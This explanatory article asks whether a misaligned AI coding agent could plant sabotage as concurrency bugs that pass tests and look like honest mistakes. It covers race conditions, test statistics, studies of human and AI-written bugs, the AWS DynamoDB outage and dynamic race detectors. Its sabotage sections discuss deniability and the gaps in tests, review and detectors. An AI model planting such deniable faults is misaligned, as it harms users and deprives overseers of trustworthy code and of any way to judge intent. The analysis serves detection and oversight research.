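# Could AI-written code hide sabotage in concurrency bugs that pass tests?

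## What is a race condition, and why can a program that has one pass its tests?

A race condition is a fault in a program that does several things at once, in which the result can be right or wrong depending on which of them happens first. Such a program can pass its tests for years if the order happens to be a safe one each time the tests run. When it finally fails, the cause looks like an ordinary mistake because human programmers make the same one. AI agents now write software too, which raises the question of whether an agent working against its users could hide sabotage in race conditions, and whether anyone would be able to tell.

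### Threads, and the order in which they run

Most programs of any size do more than one thing at a time. A browser, for example, draws a page while it fetches the pictures. Programs usually do this with threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. *Navigating the Concurrency Landscape* (Upadhyay, Laxmi and Naval, 2023) contrasts threads with processes, which have separate memory. Sharing memory lets threads work together quickly, but it also means that one thread can change a value while another is halfway through using it.

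A part of the operating system called the scheduler decides which thread runs when, and it can suspend a thread between almost any two instructions. Write down the steps of all the threads in a single line, in the order in which they took effect, and you have an interleaving. (On machines with several processor cores this is a simplification, because the cores may not agree on the order of events in memory, but it will do here.)

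*The Problem with Threads* (Lee, 2006) describes a single-threaded program as a rule that takes the machine from one state to the next, so the starting state determines everything that follows. With two threads there are two rules, and either one may apply at each step. The same program with the same input can therefore end in different states.

### A counter that loses count

In a simple example, two threads, A and B, each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0. The addition is one line of source code, but the machine accesses memory at least twice to do it, first to read the current value and then to write back that value plus one. Each thread reads before it writes, so the two threads' four steps can happen in six orders.

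| Order of steps | Final value |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

The counter reaches 2 only if one thread finishes before the other begins. In the other four orders, both threads read 0 and write 1, so one update is lost. The program continues without crashing, but its count is one too low.

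The four bad orders are much less likely than the two good ones, so the program fails far less often than two times in three. The gap between the read and the write is tiny, and if B starts even slightly later than A, A has usually finished. Someone who runs this program by hand will probably see it print 2 every time.

The standard fix is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If each thread takes the lock before it reads and releases it after it writes, only the first two rows of the table remain possible.

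### Data races, race conditions and their relatives

The counter without a lock contains a data race, which means that two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes, and nothing orders the two accesses. A race condition is a fault in which the correctness of the result depends on timing. People who work on concurrency often confuse the two terms (Regehr admits to this in *Race Condition vs. Data Race*), but a program can have either one without the other.

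A program can have a race condition even if it has no data race. In a teaching example from York University, a deposit takes a lock, reads the balance and releases the lock. It then adds the new money, takes the lock again and writes the result. Every access to the balance happens under the lock, so there is no data race. But if the balance is $100 and deposits of $50 and $30 arrive together, both threads can read $100 before either writes. The account then ends at $150 or $130 instead of $180. This is the same lost update as in the counter example, but a casual reader might miss it because the locks are where they would expect them.

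Regehr also builds the reverse case. A money transfer runs correctly under one lock, but just before it starts, the thread marks both accounts as active without taking any lock. Those marks are a data race. If their only use is to pick accounts for an audit in the evening, after the transfers have stopped, they do no harm. (In C and C++ the language standard leaves the behavior of any program with a data race undefined, so "no harm" depends on the language as well.)

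Anyone who can observe a program's memory accesses can recognize a data race without knowing what the program is for, but recognizing the faulty deposit requires knowing that a bank must not lose money. Such rules are called invariants, and large programs have many, mostly unwritten. Regehr challenges readers to list all the invariants in Firefox or Linux.

Fiedor, Křena and colleagues (2010), in *A Uniform Classification of Common Concurrency Errors*, define three more kinds of fault:

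- An atomicity violation occurs when another thread interrupts steps that were meant to happen as one unit. Formally, the run is not equivalent to any run in which those units took place one after another. The two deposits fit this definition, since either order of two complete deposits gives $180, and $150 matches neither.
- In an order violation, some instructions run in an order other than the expected one, as when one thread uses an object that another thread has not yet set up.
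- A deadlock is a set of threads that are all stuck, each waiting for something that only another member of the set could do. In the textbook case two threads each hold one lock and wait for the other's.

"Concurrency bug" covers all of these and means any fault that appears only under some interleavings. The categories overlap, and the unprotected counter is a data race, a race condition and an atomicity violation. Fiedor and colleagues complain that different authors use the same word for different errors, so two studies that report different totals for "races" may be counting different things.

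The words "meant" and "expected" in the definitions refer to the programmer's intent. To judge that code violates atomicity, a reviewer has to decide which operations the programmer intended to be indivisible, and the code often doesn't record that. Some of the difficulty of judging intent therefore exists even when the author is honest.

### Counting the orders

Musuvathi and Qadeer, in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, give the general count. For n threads that each take k steps, the number of interleavings can be as large as

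(nk)! / (k!)^n

The numerator counts every way of ordering all nk steps. Each thread's own steps must stay in sequence, so we divide by k! once for each thread. The counter therefore has 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 interleavings. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings, and four threads of ten steps each have about 4.7 × 10^21. Real threads take millions of steps, so they have far more interleavings than these examples.

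These numbers are upper limits, because locks and waiting rule out many orders, and a large share of the remaining orders differ only in ways that cannot affect the result, such as when two threads work on unrelated data. A bug can also appear in more than one of the 10^21 orders. Musuvathi and Qadeer's search found nine previously unknown bugs in real programs, and each could be triggered by interrupting a running thread at most twice, at the wrong moments. The failing orders can therefore be quite simple, but an ordinary test cannot force them to occur, unlike special tools that control the interleaving.

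### What an ordinary test samples

The person who writes an ordinary test chooses an input, and the test runs the program on it and compares the output with the right answer. But the scheduler determines the order in which the threads' steps run, and usually nobody records that order.

Code coverage, the standard measure of how thorough a set of tests is, does not help much for race conditions. It is the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. A single run of the two-thread counter executes every line, so coverage is 100 percent, but it tries only one of the six possible orders of the threads' steps.

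Lee describes an example from the Ptolemy Project, a research group at Berkeley. In early 2000 the group wrote the core of Ptolemy II, a modeling program. Concurrency experts, including Lee, reviewed the code. The tests reached 100 percent coverage and ran every night on a two-processor machine, where threads behaved differently than on the developers' single-processor machines. The system came into wide use, and every use ran this code, but it didn't deadlock until April 26, 2004, four years later.

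That is one anecdote, and Lee says the same process had caught many other concurrency bugs. Lee thinks this one stayed hidden so long because switching between threads has a high overhead, so machines do it seldom and only a tiny percentage of the possible interleavings ever occur. Lee also conjectured that most multithreaded programs were full of such bugs, and that the coming multicore machines would expose so many of them that computers would become nearly unusable. Multicore machines arrived and computers stayed usable, so the strong form of the conjecture was wrong. It is still true that a program can run for a long time without failing and contain a serious fault.

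Some programmers look for race conditions with stress tests, running the program under heavy load for hours or days in the hope that a bad order turns up. Musuvathi and Qadeer wrote in 2007 that even after days of stress testing, the share of schedules explored is "unknown and likely very low". In *REINS*, Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026) still describe these bugs as hard to expose by stress testing.

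Even the right order may not be enough to cause a failure. *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (2025) points out that some of these failures also need a particular combination of inputs and surrounding conditions. The test must then detect the failure. A deadlock is hard to miss, but a test catches a lost deposit only if it adds up the money afterward. Suppose one test run in ten uses an input that could trigger a fault, one such run in a hundred hits a bad order, and one bad result in ten fails a check. The tests then report the fault in one run out of 10,000, even though none of these events is very rare on its own.

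### The arithmetic of repeated tests

How much does it help to run the test again? Say that a fault shows itself in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent. One run comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and N runs all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1/10,000, the chance of exposing the fault at least once is about 9.5 percent in 1,000 runs and only 63 percent in 10,000. Even 1,000 runs is unusual. *Multithreaded Java program test generation* (Edelstein, Farchi and colleagues, 2002) described the common practice as running a test once unless it failed.

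Surgeons face the inverse problem when an operation has gone well n times in a row and they want to know how dangerous it might still be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends what is often called the rule of three, which says that for n above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. This follows from the formula above, because the probability of n clean runs is roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3.

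To show with 95 percent confidence that a test fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run lasts a minute, the runs take about three weeks on one machine, and they cover only one test on one version of the code.

A fault that rarely appears in testing can appear often in use. With the same p, a service that executes the faulty code ten million times a day will fail about a thousand times a day. The damage could be large, but that many failures will also attract attention fairly soon. A fault that stays unnoticed for years in heavily used code must be much rarer than that, produce errors that nobody checks for, or depend on conditions that hardly ever arise.

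### Why the real odds are worse

All of this assumed independent runs, but real runs are not independent. Edelstein and colleagues observed that a short test that does not depend on network load or delays in input and output will usually produce the same interleaving each time. The scheduler follows fixed rules, so it makes the same decisions under the same circumstances. A second paper on their testing tool, *Framework for testing multi-threaded Java programs*, says that rerunning tests without doing something to change the interleaving "yields almost no benefits".

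Edelstein and colleagues ran their experiments on a single processor. Several cores running at once add some variation of their own, so "almost no benefits" is probably too strong as a general rule today. But *MUZZ* (2020), a paper on automated bug-hunting in multithreaded programs, makes the milder claim that runs made back to back tend to meet similar processor load, memory use and disk activity, which reduces the variety of orders in which the threads run. It therefore seems safe to say that repeating a test helps less than the formula predicts.

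Suppose, for example, that a fault never appears under light load but appears in one run in 100 under heavy load, and that the load is heavy on one night in 100. Averaged over all nights, p is again 1/10,000. But a team that makes all 1,000 of its runs in a single night can see the fault only if that night is a heavy one, so its chance is about 1 percent instead of 9.5 percent. Making 30,000 runs that night would hardly change the figure, and the rule of three would bound the failure rate only for that night's conditions. This is why developers hunting a rare failure vary the input size, the number of threads and the hardware, as *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* reports.

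Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, had an outage that began late on October 19, 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives "a latent race condition" as the root cause. The race was between separate copies of a program rather than threads sharing memory, but the logic is the same. Each copy applied plans that updated the network addresses of a large database service, and each checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy was delayed for so unusually long that its check was out of date by the time it applied its plan, and it overwrote a newer one. The other copy, which was cleaning up old plans, then deleted the older plan that had just been applied, leaving the service's address record empty. The database service was disrupted for almost three hours, and knock-on failures lasted until the following afternoon. Updates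 normally finished quickly enough for the single check to be sufficient, so a test under normal conditions would very likely have passed.

### Sabotage, and three questions to keep apart

The bugs described so far have all been accidents. Sabotage is harm that the code's author causes on purpose. Here the author is a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with limited supervision. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. A misaligned agent can also make locking mistakes by accident, so a bug in its code is not necessarily sabotage.

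A fault is deniable if someone could credibly explain it as an honest mistake. Deniability therefore depends partly on the code and partly on what people know about the mistakes honest authors make. The deposit with two separate locks is deniable because it is the kind of mistake a student makes.

When people ask whether such sabotage would be "caught", they may have any of three questions in mind.

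For a fault to be found, someone has to learn that something is wrong. That took four years for the Ptolemy deadlock and minutes for the AWS outage.

Understanding a race condition means working out which orders of execution fail and why. A bank can know for months that its books do not balance before anyone traces the discrepancy to the gap between two locks. Until someone understands the cause, any repair is a guess, and a change that only shifts the timing can hide the symptom without fixing the fault.

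Even a complete understanding of a fault may not show whether someone put it there deliberately. AWS explained its race condition step by step, and there is no reason to think it was anything but an accident, but the explanation of the mechanism would read the same if someone had planted the fault.

Users who only want working software need only understand the bug and fix it. Deciding whether to keep trusting the agent also requires judging whether the bug was deliberate, and the faulty code is often poor evidence of that. If honest programmers often make the same mistake, finding it once in an agent's code should raise suspicion only slightly.

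## How common are concurrency bugs in code written by people and by AI?

Honest programmers often make concurrency mistakes. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, probably fix several on an average day. A more precise estimate is difficult because most researchers start with bugs that have already been found and look for what they have in common. Their studies describe well what honest mistakes look like, but are poor evidence of how many there are. The evidence on AI-written code is more recent and more limited, and each study counts something slightly different.

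### What accidental bugs look like

The founding study, *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008), collected concurrency bugs from four large open-source programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office suite. Other researchers had earlier used programs that students made buggy on purpose, but Lu and colleagues wanted accidental bugs. They searched databases of more than half a million bug reports for words such as "race" and "deadlock", picked about 500 reports that explained the cause clearly, and checked them by hand. They found 105 bugs caused by a programmer's wrong assumption about concurrent execution, of which 31 were deadlocks and 74 were not.

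Most of the 105 bugs were simple once understood. For 96 percent, running the steps of just two threads in a certain order guaranteed the failure. For 92 percent, setting the order of at most four memory accesses was enough. The counter that loses an update is this simple, because it fails whenever both reads come before either write.

This makes it easier to build tools that find such bugs. Two threads that make 500 memory accesses each can interleave in about 3 × 10^299 ways, but their 1,000 accesses contain only about 41 billion groups of four. A tool can quickly rule out most of these groups, for instance because the accesses concern unrelated data.

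Many of the programmers' first attempts to fix these bugs were wrong. Locks are the textbook remedy, but programmers fixed 73 percent of the non-deadlock bugs without adding or changing locks, for example by checking a condition again before acting on it, reordering statements or redesigning a data structure. The most common fix for deadlocks (61 percent) was to stop one thread from taking one of the locks, which removes the deadlock but can leave data unprotected. It is therefore fairly normal for an honest programmer's patch to fix one concurrency bug and introduce another.

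Lu and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their four programs. They also note that people under-report concurrency bugs, because failures are hard to report when users can't reproduce them. A bug that needs six threads to run in a rare order is less likely to be clearly explained in a bug database than one that needs two, so the 96 percent may partly reflect which bugs people manage to solve.

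### The Linux kernel

Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) did similar work on an operating system in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*. They took the kernel's public commits (recorded changes to the code) from January 2019 to June 2023 and filtered them by keyword. Two reviewers then read 1,633 of the remaining commits, often spending several hours on a single one, and confirmed that 200 fixed a concurrency bug.

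| | Four applications (2008) | Linux kernel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 105 | 200 |
| Two threads are enough to cause the failure | 96% | 98.5% |
| Atomicity or order violations, as a share of non-deadlock bugs | 97% | 90.7% |
| Deadlocks, as a share of all bugs | 29.5% | 24.5% |
| Deadlocks that a single thread can cause | 22% | 32.7% |

The two sets of bugs look similar, although the samples are not strictly comparable. The typical mistake in both is to assume that a series of steps will run without interference, or that one event will always happen before another.

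Gong and colleagues describe one kernel bug that affected encrypted network connections. A thread lowered a count of unfinished jobs to zero and then signaled that the work was done. A second thread could read the zero before the signal came and reset the signal at the wrong moment, and the connection was lost. The programmers had thought about concurrency, since they used special operations that make each access to the count safe, but they had not protected the sequence as a whole. The bank deposit with two separate locks fails in the same way.

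The main differences come from hardware. An interrupt is a signal from a device, such as a network card that has just received data, that makes the processor pause its current work and run a special routine. Of the 200 bugs, 55 (27.5 percent) appear only if an interrupt arrives at the wrong moment. Interrupts also cause some of the deadlocks with one thread, in which a thread holds a lock, an interrupt suspends it, and the interrupt routine waits for the lock that the suspended thread can't release. Gong and colleagues do not count interrupt routines as threads, so some of the bugs for which "two threads are enough" also need an interrupt.

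Of the 200 bugs, 88 were in drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular devices. In 61 of those, the fault was in code that registers, starts, suspends or resets a device, for example when one thread sets up a device while another is removing it. Syzbot, a public service, tests the kernel continuously in virtual machines, but 90 of the 200 bugs cannot appear there because they depend on hardware those machines lack.

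The records show how these bugs were found in only 85 cases. People found 56 through code review, in-house testing or debugging, and automated tools found the other 29, 18 of them by Syzbot. None of the 85 were found by static analysis, which examines code without running it. Because the records don't show how the other 115 bugs were found, the split of about two to one between people and tools is a rough indication at best. Only 7.5 percent of the bugs came with steps for reproducing the failure.

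The bugs also lasted a long time. For the 104 whose introducing commit is known, an average of 1,258 days passed between that commit and the fix, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs of all kinds. These accidental concurrency bugs therefore survived for almost three and a half years on average in heavily used and closely watched code, and that average leaves out the bugs nobody has found yet.

### From a collection of bugs to a rate

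Gong and colleagues came close to measuring how often programmers make these mistakes, though neither study was designed to do so. To test their keyword filter, they read 100 randomly chosen kernel commits and found that five fixed a concurrency bug. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.6 to 11 percent.

The paper's other numbers allow a second estimate. The keyword filter selected 63,022 of the 376,288 commits in the period. About 12 percent of the selected commits that the reviewers read fixed a concurrency bug, which suggests about 7,700 fixes in total, or 2 percent of all commits. This is probably too low, because the filter missed two of the five fixes in the random sample. If the true figure is between 2 and 5 percent, kernel developers fixed roughly five to twelve concurrency bugs a day.

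These are repairs, so there were at least this many mistakes. They also come from a program in which nearly everything runs concurrently and shares memory. A typical business application should have far fewer concurrency bugs per commit, because most of its code never touches another thread's data. Since the human error rate depends on the kind of code, a fair comparison has to match an AI agent's code with the same kind of code written by people.

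### The AWS race in detail

The AWS outage of October 2025 is a useful case because the engineers had planned for concurrency. AWS describes a system of two programs. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, the machines that spread incoming traffic, and regularly produces a new plan for which ones each network address should point to. The DNS Enactor applies the plans. Three independent copies of the Enactor run in separate zones so that updates continue if one fails.

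The designers expected these copies to interfere with each other. Each update to an address was a transaction, which took effect completely or not at all, and a copy would try again later if another was already updating the same address. Shortly before the outage, one copy had to retry several times, and the delay made its check out of date.

Meanwhile the Planner kept producing plans, so the slow copy's plan was many generations old by the time it overwrote the newer one. The other copy's clean-up deletes plans that old.

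Each of these parts makes sense separately. Transactions prevented any single update from being left half done, but nothing made the check and the later updates one unit, so this was an atomicity violation on the scale of a data center. The clean-up rule was safe as long as no very old plan was in use. The spare copies did not help, because the deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, and people had to repair it by hand.

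The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers traced it to the address records by 12:38 a.m. and restored them by 2:25, but by then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. The program that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each one and needs the database to keep the leases current. Many leases lapsed during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but this took so long that the attempts timed out and more work queued up. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but launches of new virtual machines did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

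Afterward, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition. In its account, AWS calls the defect "latent" but doesn't say when it entered the code, so nobody outside the company can tell how many times an Enactor had previously run late without causing harm.

### Testing AI models on concurrent programs

AI models learned to program largely from code that people wrote, so they probably make the same mistakes. The most direct test so far is *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark, or standard set, of 115 problems. Of these, 43 come from a well-known textbook on concurrency in Java. The other 72 are variations that a Gemini model wrote and the researchers kept after checking them by hand. A typical problem is to write a counter that several threads can safely increase.

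Each of 23 AI models received a description of the problem and had to return a complete program in a single file, with a small, fixed number of threads. If the program compiled, a model checker called Java Pathfinder systematically worked through the possible thread interleavings, within set limits. It looked for deadlocks, unsynchronized access to shared variables, and crashes. A program passed only if the tool reported no problems.

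| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed at least once in three | Race conditions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 of 115 (77.4%) | 105 (91.3%) | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 of 115 (67.8%) | 91 (79.1%) | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 of 115 (66.1%) | 85 (73.9%) | 5 | 6 |

The last two columns, which refer to the first attempt, imply a race condition or a deadlock in roughly 7 percent of GPT-5's programs and 10 percent of those from the other two models. Most failures were of other kinds, mainly crashes from unhandled errors, some of them unrelated to timing. Java Pathfinder also stopped early on 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's programs. Huang and colleagues count those as failures but concede that they may be inconclusive, so the model's pass rate could be too low.

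The error counts may be unreliable. The paper lists 22 errors for GPT-5's 26 failed programs and 28 for Gemini 3 Pro's 39, so some failures have no stated cause. The deadlocks listed for the 23 models add up to 47, but the printed total is 68. If all of Gemini 3 Pro's unexplained failures were races or deadlocks, its rate would be 19 percent instead of 10. It probably isn't that high, but the table doesn't rule it out.

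Comparing race counts across all 23 models would also be misleading, because programs that fail to compile never run and so can't have races. Zephyr, a small open model, had no race conditions or deadlocks, but nearly all of its programs failed to compile. GPT-5 had only two compilation errors. As models improve, they make fewer of the mistakes that a compiler catches, so timing errors can make up a larger share of the remaining errors even if their number falls.

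Gemini 3 Pro passed 66 percent of the time on a single attempt, and it passed at least once in three attempts on 74 percent of the problems. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 96 percent, so the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. The checker may explain some of this, since a problem that makes Java Pathfinder stop early once may do so every time. Still, the result suggests that one model's errors are much less varied than those of a group of programmers might be, and a company whose agents all run on the same model could end up with the same unintentional mistake in many places.

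To test how reliable a pass was, Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that had passed at the first attempt, across all the models, and judged 106 of them (92 percent) correct. Of the other nine, two had threads that never interacted, so nothing could go wrong between them, and four handed around the wrong values. This check did not measure how often the tool rejects correct programs.

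The tool's race detector also reports only data races, so the bank deposit that takes its lock twice would have passed unless the program explicitly tested that the money adds up. The deposit bug belongs to the largest group in the kernel study, atomicity violations. The gap in detection may be small for problems this simple, because the reading by hand would have caught some such bugs and none of the nine faulty programs is a clear example of one. It would be larger in a program with many unwritten rules.

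The problems are also easier than real work in some ways. They are short, they come from a textbook that has been in print since 2006, and the prompt states what the threads must do. But the test was harder than real work in that the models had only one attempt at each program, while a coding agent can compile its code, run it and try again. Huang and colleagues did not give the problems to human programmers, so the figures don't show whether AI is better or worse than people at solving them. The three models tested are no longer the best available, because their developers have since released newer ones. The benchmark has a public leaderboard for later results.

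### Other counts of bugs in AI-written code

General studies of AI-written code find few concurrency bugs. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks and ran them through SonarQube, a static analysis tool. Concurrency problems made up 9.81 percent of the bugs SonarQube flagged in Claude Sonnet 4's code, and between 1.26 and 2.82 percent for the other four models, which included GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

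These are shares of flagged bugs, and the counts are small, at about 41 warnings in 371,000 lines of code for Claude Sonnet 4 and between five and seven warnings for each of the other four. Two of the three collections of tasks consist of short exercises, in which threads are rarely useful. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most code of the five, and Sabra and colleagues do not report how many of the programs used threads, so we can't tell whether the model was worse at concurrency or just used it more.

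The tool also has only five concurrency rules out of roughly 550, and they look for specific, well-known mistakes, such as misusing a Java keyword meant to make changes to a variable visible to other threads. All three researchers work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube and benefits from their conclusion that AI-written code needs static analysis. If anything, though, their study undercounts concurrency bugs, because five rules will miss most of the faults that Lu and colleagues collected.

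*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, November 2026) lists 87 types of problem that developers have noticed in AI-written code. The researchers searched GitHub for commits in which developers blamed an AI tool for the fault they were fixing, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They also read conversations in which ChatGPT apologized for a mistake in its code, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI.

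One of the 87, incorrect synchronization or atomicity, accounts for 7 of the 868 problems (0.8 percent): three commits, one exchange in a conversation and three passages in interviews. Calls to functions that don't exist came up 68 times. For comparison, Gong and colleagues mention more than 20,000 bug fixes in the kernel in 2022 alone. If fixes for concurrency bugs make up 2 to 5 percent of all commits, they would be very roughly a tenth to a fifth of those bug fixes.

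Part of the contrast must come from the kind of code, since few people ask ChatGPT for kernel drivers. But the method also favors mistakes that users notice quickly. A call to a missing function fails the first time anyone runs the program, while the user still has the conversation open. A race may show up months later as a wrong total, and whoever tracks it down then has to remember that an AI tool wrote the line and take the trouble to report it. Nineteen of the 20 people interviewed did say that AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by simple inspection.

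The low count may also reflect how recent most AI-written code is. Tufano and colleagues collected commits from January 2022 to October 2025, and AI tools wrote much less code early in that period than at the end. If a race in AI-written code lasts about as long as the average concurrency bug in the kernel, one introduced in mid-2025 will be found around the end of 2028. We would therefore expect a low count whether AI tools rarely made such mistakes or made many that nobody has found yet.

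### Large codebases and current agents

These studies do not measure how often current agents accidentally introduce concurrency bugs when they work on large, real codebases, which is the rate most relevant to sabotage. CONCUR's 7 to 10 percent can't be used as an estimate of it, because all its programs had to use threads and most changes to a real program don't involve them. Sabra and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues report shares of known problems, and we would need to know how much of the code was concurrent to convert those shares into a rate per change or per line.

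The true figure could be higher or lower. A textbook problem specifies the threads and what they share. In a large program, that information is spread over many files or known only to the maintainers. Gong and colleagues found that programmers had misused locks or similar mechanisms in 59 of the 200 kernel bugs, often because they had not thought of every situation in which their code could run. An agent that has read only part of a codebase may also miss some of these situations. But an agent can search a million lines faster than a person can, and it can run a race detector after every change, which a person might find too tedious.

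Researchers could use the kernel's commit records to compare how often people and AI agents introduce concurrency bugs. Many kernel commits that fix a bug identify the commit that caused it. If the records also showed reliably which commits an agent had written, researchers could count the concurrency bugs per thousand agent-written commits and per thousand human-written ones, comparing only commits to the same part of the kernel, such as drivers. But if these bugs took the kernel's average of 1,258 days to surface, many of those that agents introduce in 2026 would not be found until 2030. Running automated detectors on both sets of commits would give an answer much sooner, but only for the bugs the detectors can find.

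## What do tools that watch a running program catch?

A tool that watches a program run can find a data race even if nothing goes wrong in that run. The unprotected counter gives a wrong total only when its two threads overlap, but the lock is missing in every run. Dynamic detectors record which threads access which memory locations, and they report a race if nothing prevented the accesses from overlapping. A detector may therefore catch a fault in its first run even if that fault makes only one test run in 10,000 fail.

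### Keeping track of locks

Many programmers follow the rule that each piece of shared data has a lock, which must be held at every access. Savage, Burrows and colleagues (1997) built Eraser, a tool that checks whether a program obeys this rule. Eraser infers which lock protects which data by watching the program run.

For each shared variable, Eraser keeps a set of locks that might protect it. The set starts with every lock in the program. Whenever a thread accesses the variable, Eraser removes from the set any lock the thread isn't holding. If the set becomes empty, no single lock protected every access, and Eraser issues a warning.

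Suppose a program has two locks, L and M. One thread changes a shared variable while holding L, which reduces Eraser's set of candidate locks for that variable from {L, M} to {L}. Later, another thread changes the variable while holding M. This removes L and leaves the set empty, so Eraser issues a warning. The code looks careful because each thread held a lock, but holding L doesn't stop a thread that holds M from changing the variable at the same time.

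Applying the rule this strictly would produce too many warnings, because programs often set up new data without a lock before any other thread can see it. Eraser therefore starts to shrink the set only when a second thread accesses the variable, and it never warns about data that threads only read after the setup. As a result, if a thread shares an object before it has finished setting it up, Eraser detects the error only if the other thread accesses the object early enough. Savage and colleagues did not think this had been a problem, but said they had no way to be sure.

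Eraser depends much less on the order of execution than an ordinary test does. When Savage and colleagues reran their tests of two server programs using two threads instead of ten, they got the same warnings. They also put two old races back into the indexing engine of AltaVista, an early web search engine. Those races had been in the code for several months before the engine's programmer found them by hand. One of the researchers, who didn't know where the races were, used Eraser to find both in several minutes.

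The main weakness is false alarms, because locks are only one way to stop threads from using the same data at the same time. In one of the servers, a main thread received each request, passed it to a worker thread and never touched it again. This was safe, but Eraser reported a race because the threads used no lock. It reported more than a hundred races in the AltaVista programs, most of them false alarms, and the researchers needed 24 annotations in the code to suppress them all.

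### Vector clocks

Other detectors take account of everything that makes one thread wait for another. They use an ordering called happens-before, which *FastTrack* (Flanagan and Freund, 2010) defines for a recorded run. One step happens before another if it comes earlier in the same thread, or if it comes earlier and both steps use the same lock. Everything a thread does before starting a second thread happens before all of the second thread's work, and that work happens before anything the first thread does after waiting for the second to end. If a happens before b and b happens before c, then a happens before c. Two accesses to the same location are a race if at least one is a write and neither happens before the other.

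To follow the chains, the detector gives every thread a vector clock, which is a list with one number per thread. With threads A and B, the first number in A's clock is A's own time. The second is the latest time in B that must have come before A's current step. Each lock has a clock too. The detector then applies three rules:

- When a thread releases a lock, the detector copies the thread's clock to the lock and adds 1 to the thread's own number.
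- When a thread takes a lock, the detector compares the thread's clock with the lock's, number by number, and gives the thread the larger of each pair.
- When a thread writes to a variable, the detector looks up who wrote to it last and at what time. If the current thread's clock has not reached that time, the two writes are a race.

In this run both threads use the lock:

| Step | A's clock | B's clock | Lock's clock | Last write to x |
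|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | none |
| A takes the lock | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | none |
| A writes x | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | A at time 1 |
| A releases the lock | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | A at time 1 |
| B takes the lock | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | A at time 1 |
| B writes x | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | B at time 1 |

Before the final write, the detector finds that A wrote x at A's time 1. B's clock now has a 1 for A, which B got from the lock, so A's write came first and there is no race.

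If B forgets the lock, its clock never learns about A:

| Step | A's clock | B's clock | Lock's clock | Last write to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | none |
| A takes the lock, writes x and releases the lock | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | A at time 1 |
| B writes x | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | race |

B's clock has a 0 for A, which is less than 1, so the detector reports a race even if A finished long before B began and x has the right value.

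Reads need similar checks, but several threads may read a variable in no particular order, so the detector sometimes has to remember more than one reader. Earlier detectors stored a vector clock for every variable. Flanagan and Freund realized that a detector needs to remember only the last write as long as no race has occurred, because all the writes so far must then be in order. This made the method practical, and their tool slowed a set of Java programs by a factor of 8.5 on average, compared with about 20 for the best earlier detector of this type and about 90 for a simple version.

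Flanagan and Freund ran FastTrack and their version of Eraser on Eclipse, a large program for software developers. Eraser flagged 960 places in the code and FastTrack flagged 27, four of which they confirmed could do real damage. A developer can read 27 warnings in an afternoon, but few would read all 960.

However, a vector-clock detector can miss a race that Eraser would catch. In an example from Savage and colleagues, two threads each change y without holding a lock, but both use the same lock for unrelated work. Thread A uses it after changing y, and thread B uses it before. If A goes first, the lock happens to put the two changes in order, so the detector misses the race. If B goes first, nothing orders the changes and the detector reports the race. Eraser warns either way, because neither thread holds a lock when it changes y.

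### Races in orders that did not happen

Predictive analysis is meant to remove this dependence on luck. It takes the record of one run and checks whether the same steps could have happened in a different order, with two conflicting accesses right next to each other. In *Efficient, Near Complete and Often Sound Hybrid Dynamic Data Race Prediction*, Sulzmann and Stadtmüller (2020) count a reordering as valid only if each thread's own steps stay in sequence, no two threads hold the same lock at once, and every read gets its value from the same write as before.

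In the example with y, the analysis can move B's job ahead of A's first step, which puts the two changes to y next to each other. It then reports the race that the vector clocks missed. But suppose A's job under the lock had written a value that B's job then read. If B's job had run first, it would have read a different value, and B might have taken a different branch and never changed y. The condition on reads rules out this reordering, because the record of one run can't show what the program would have done with another value.

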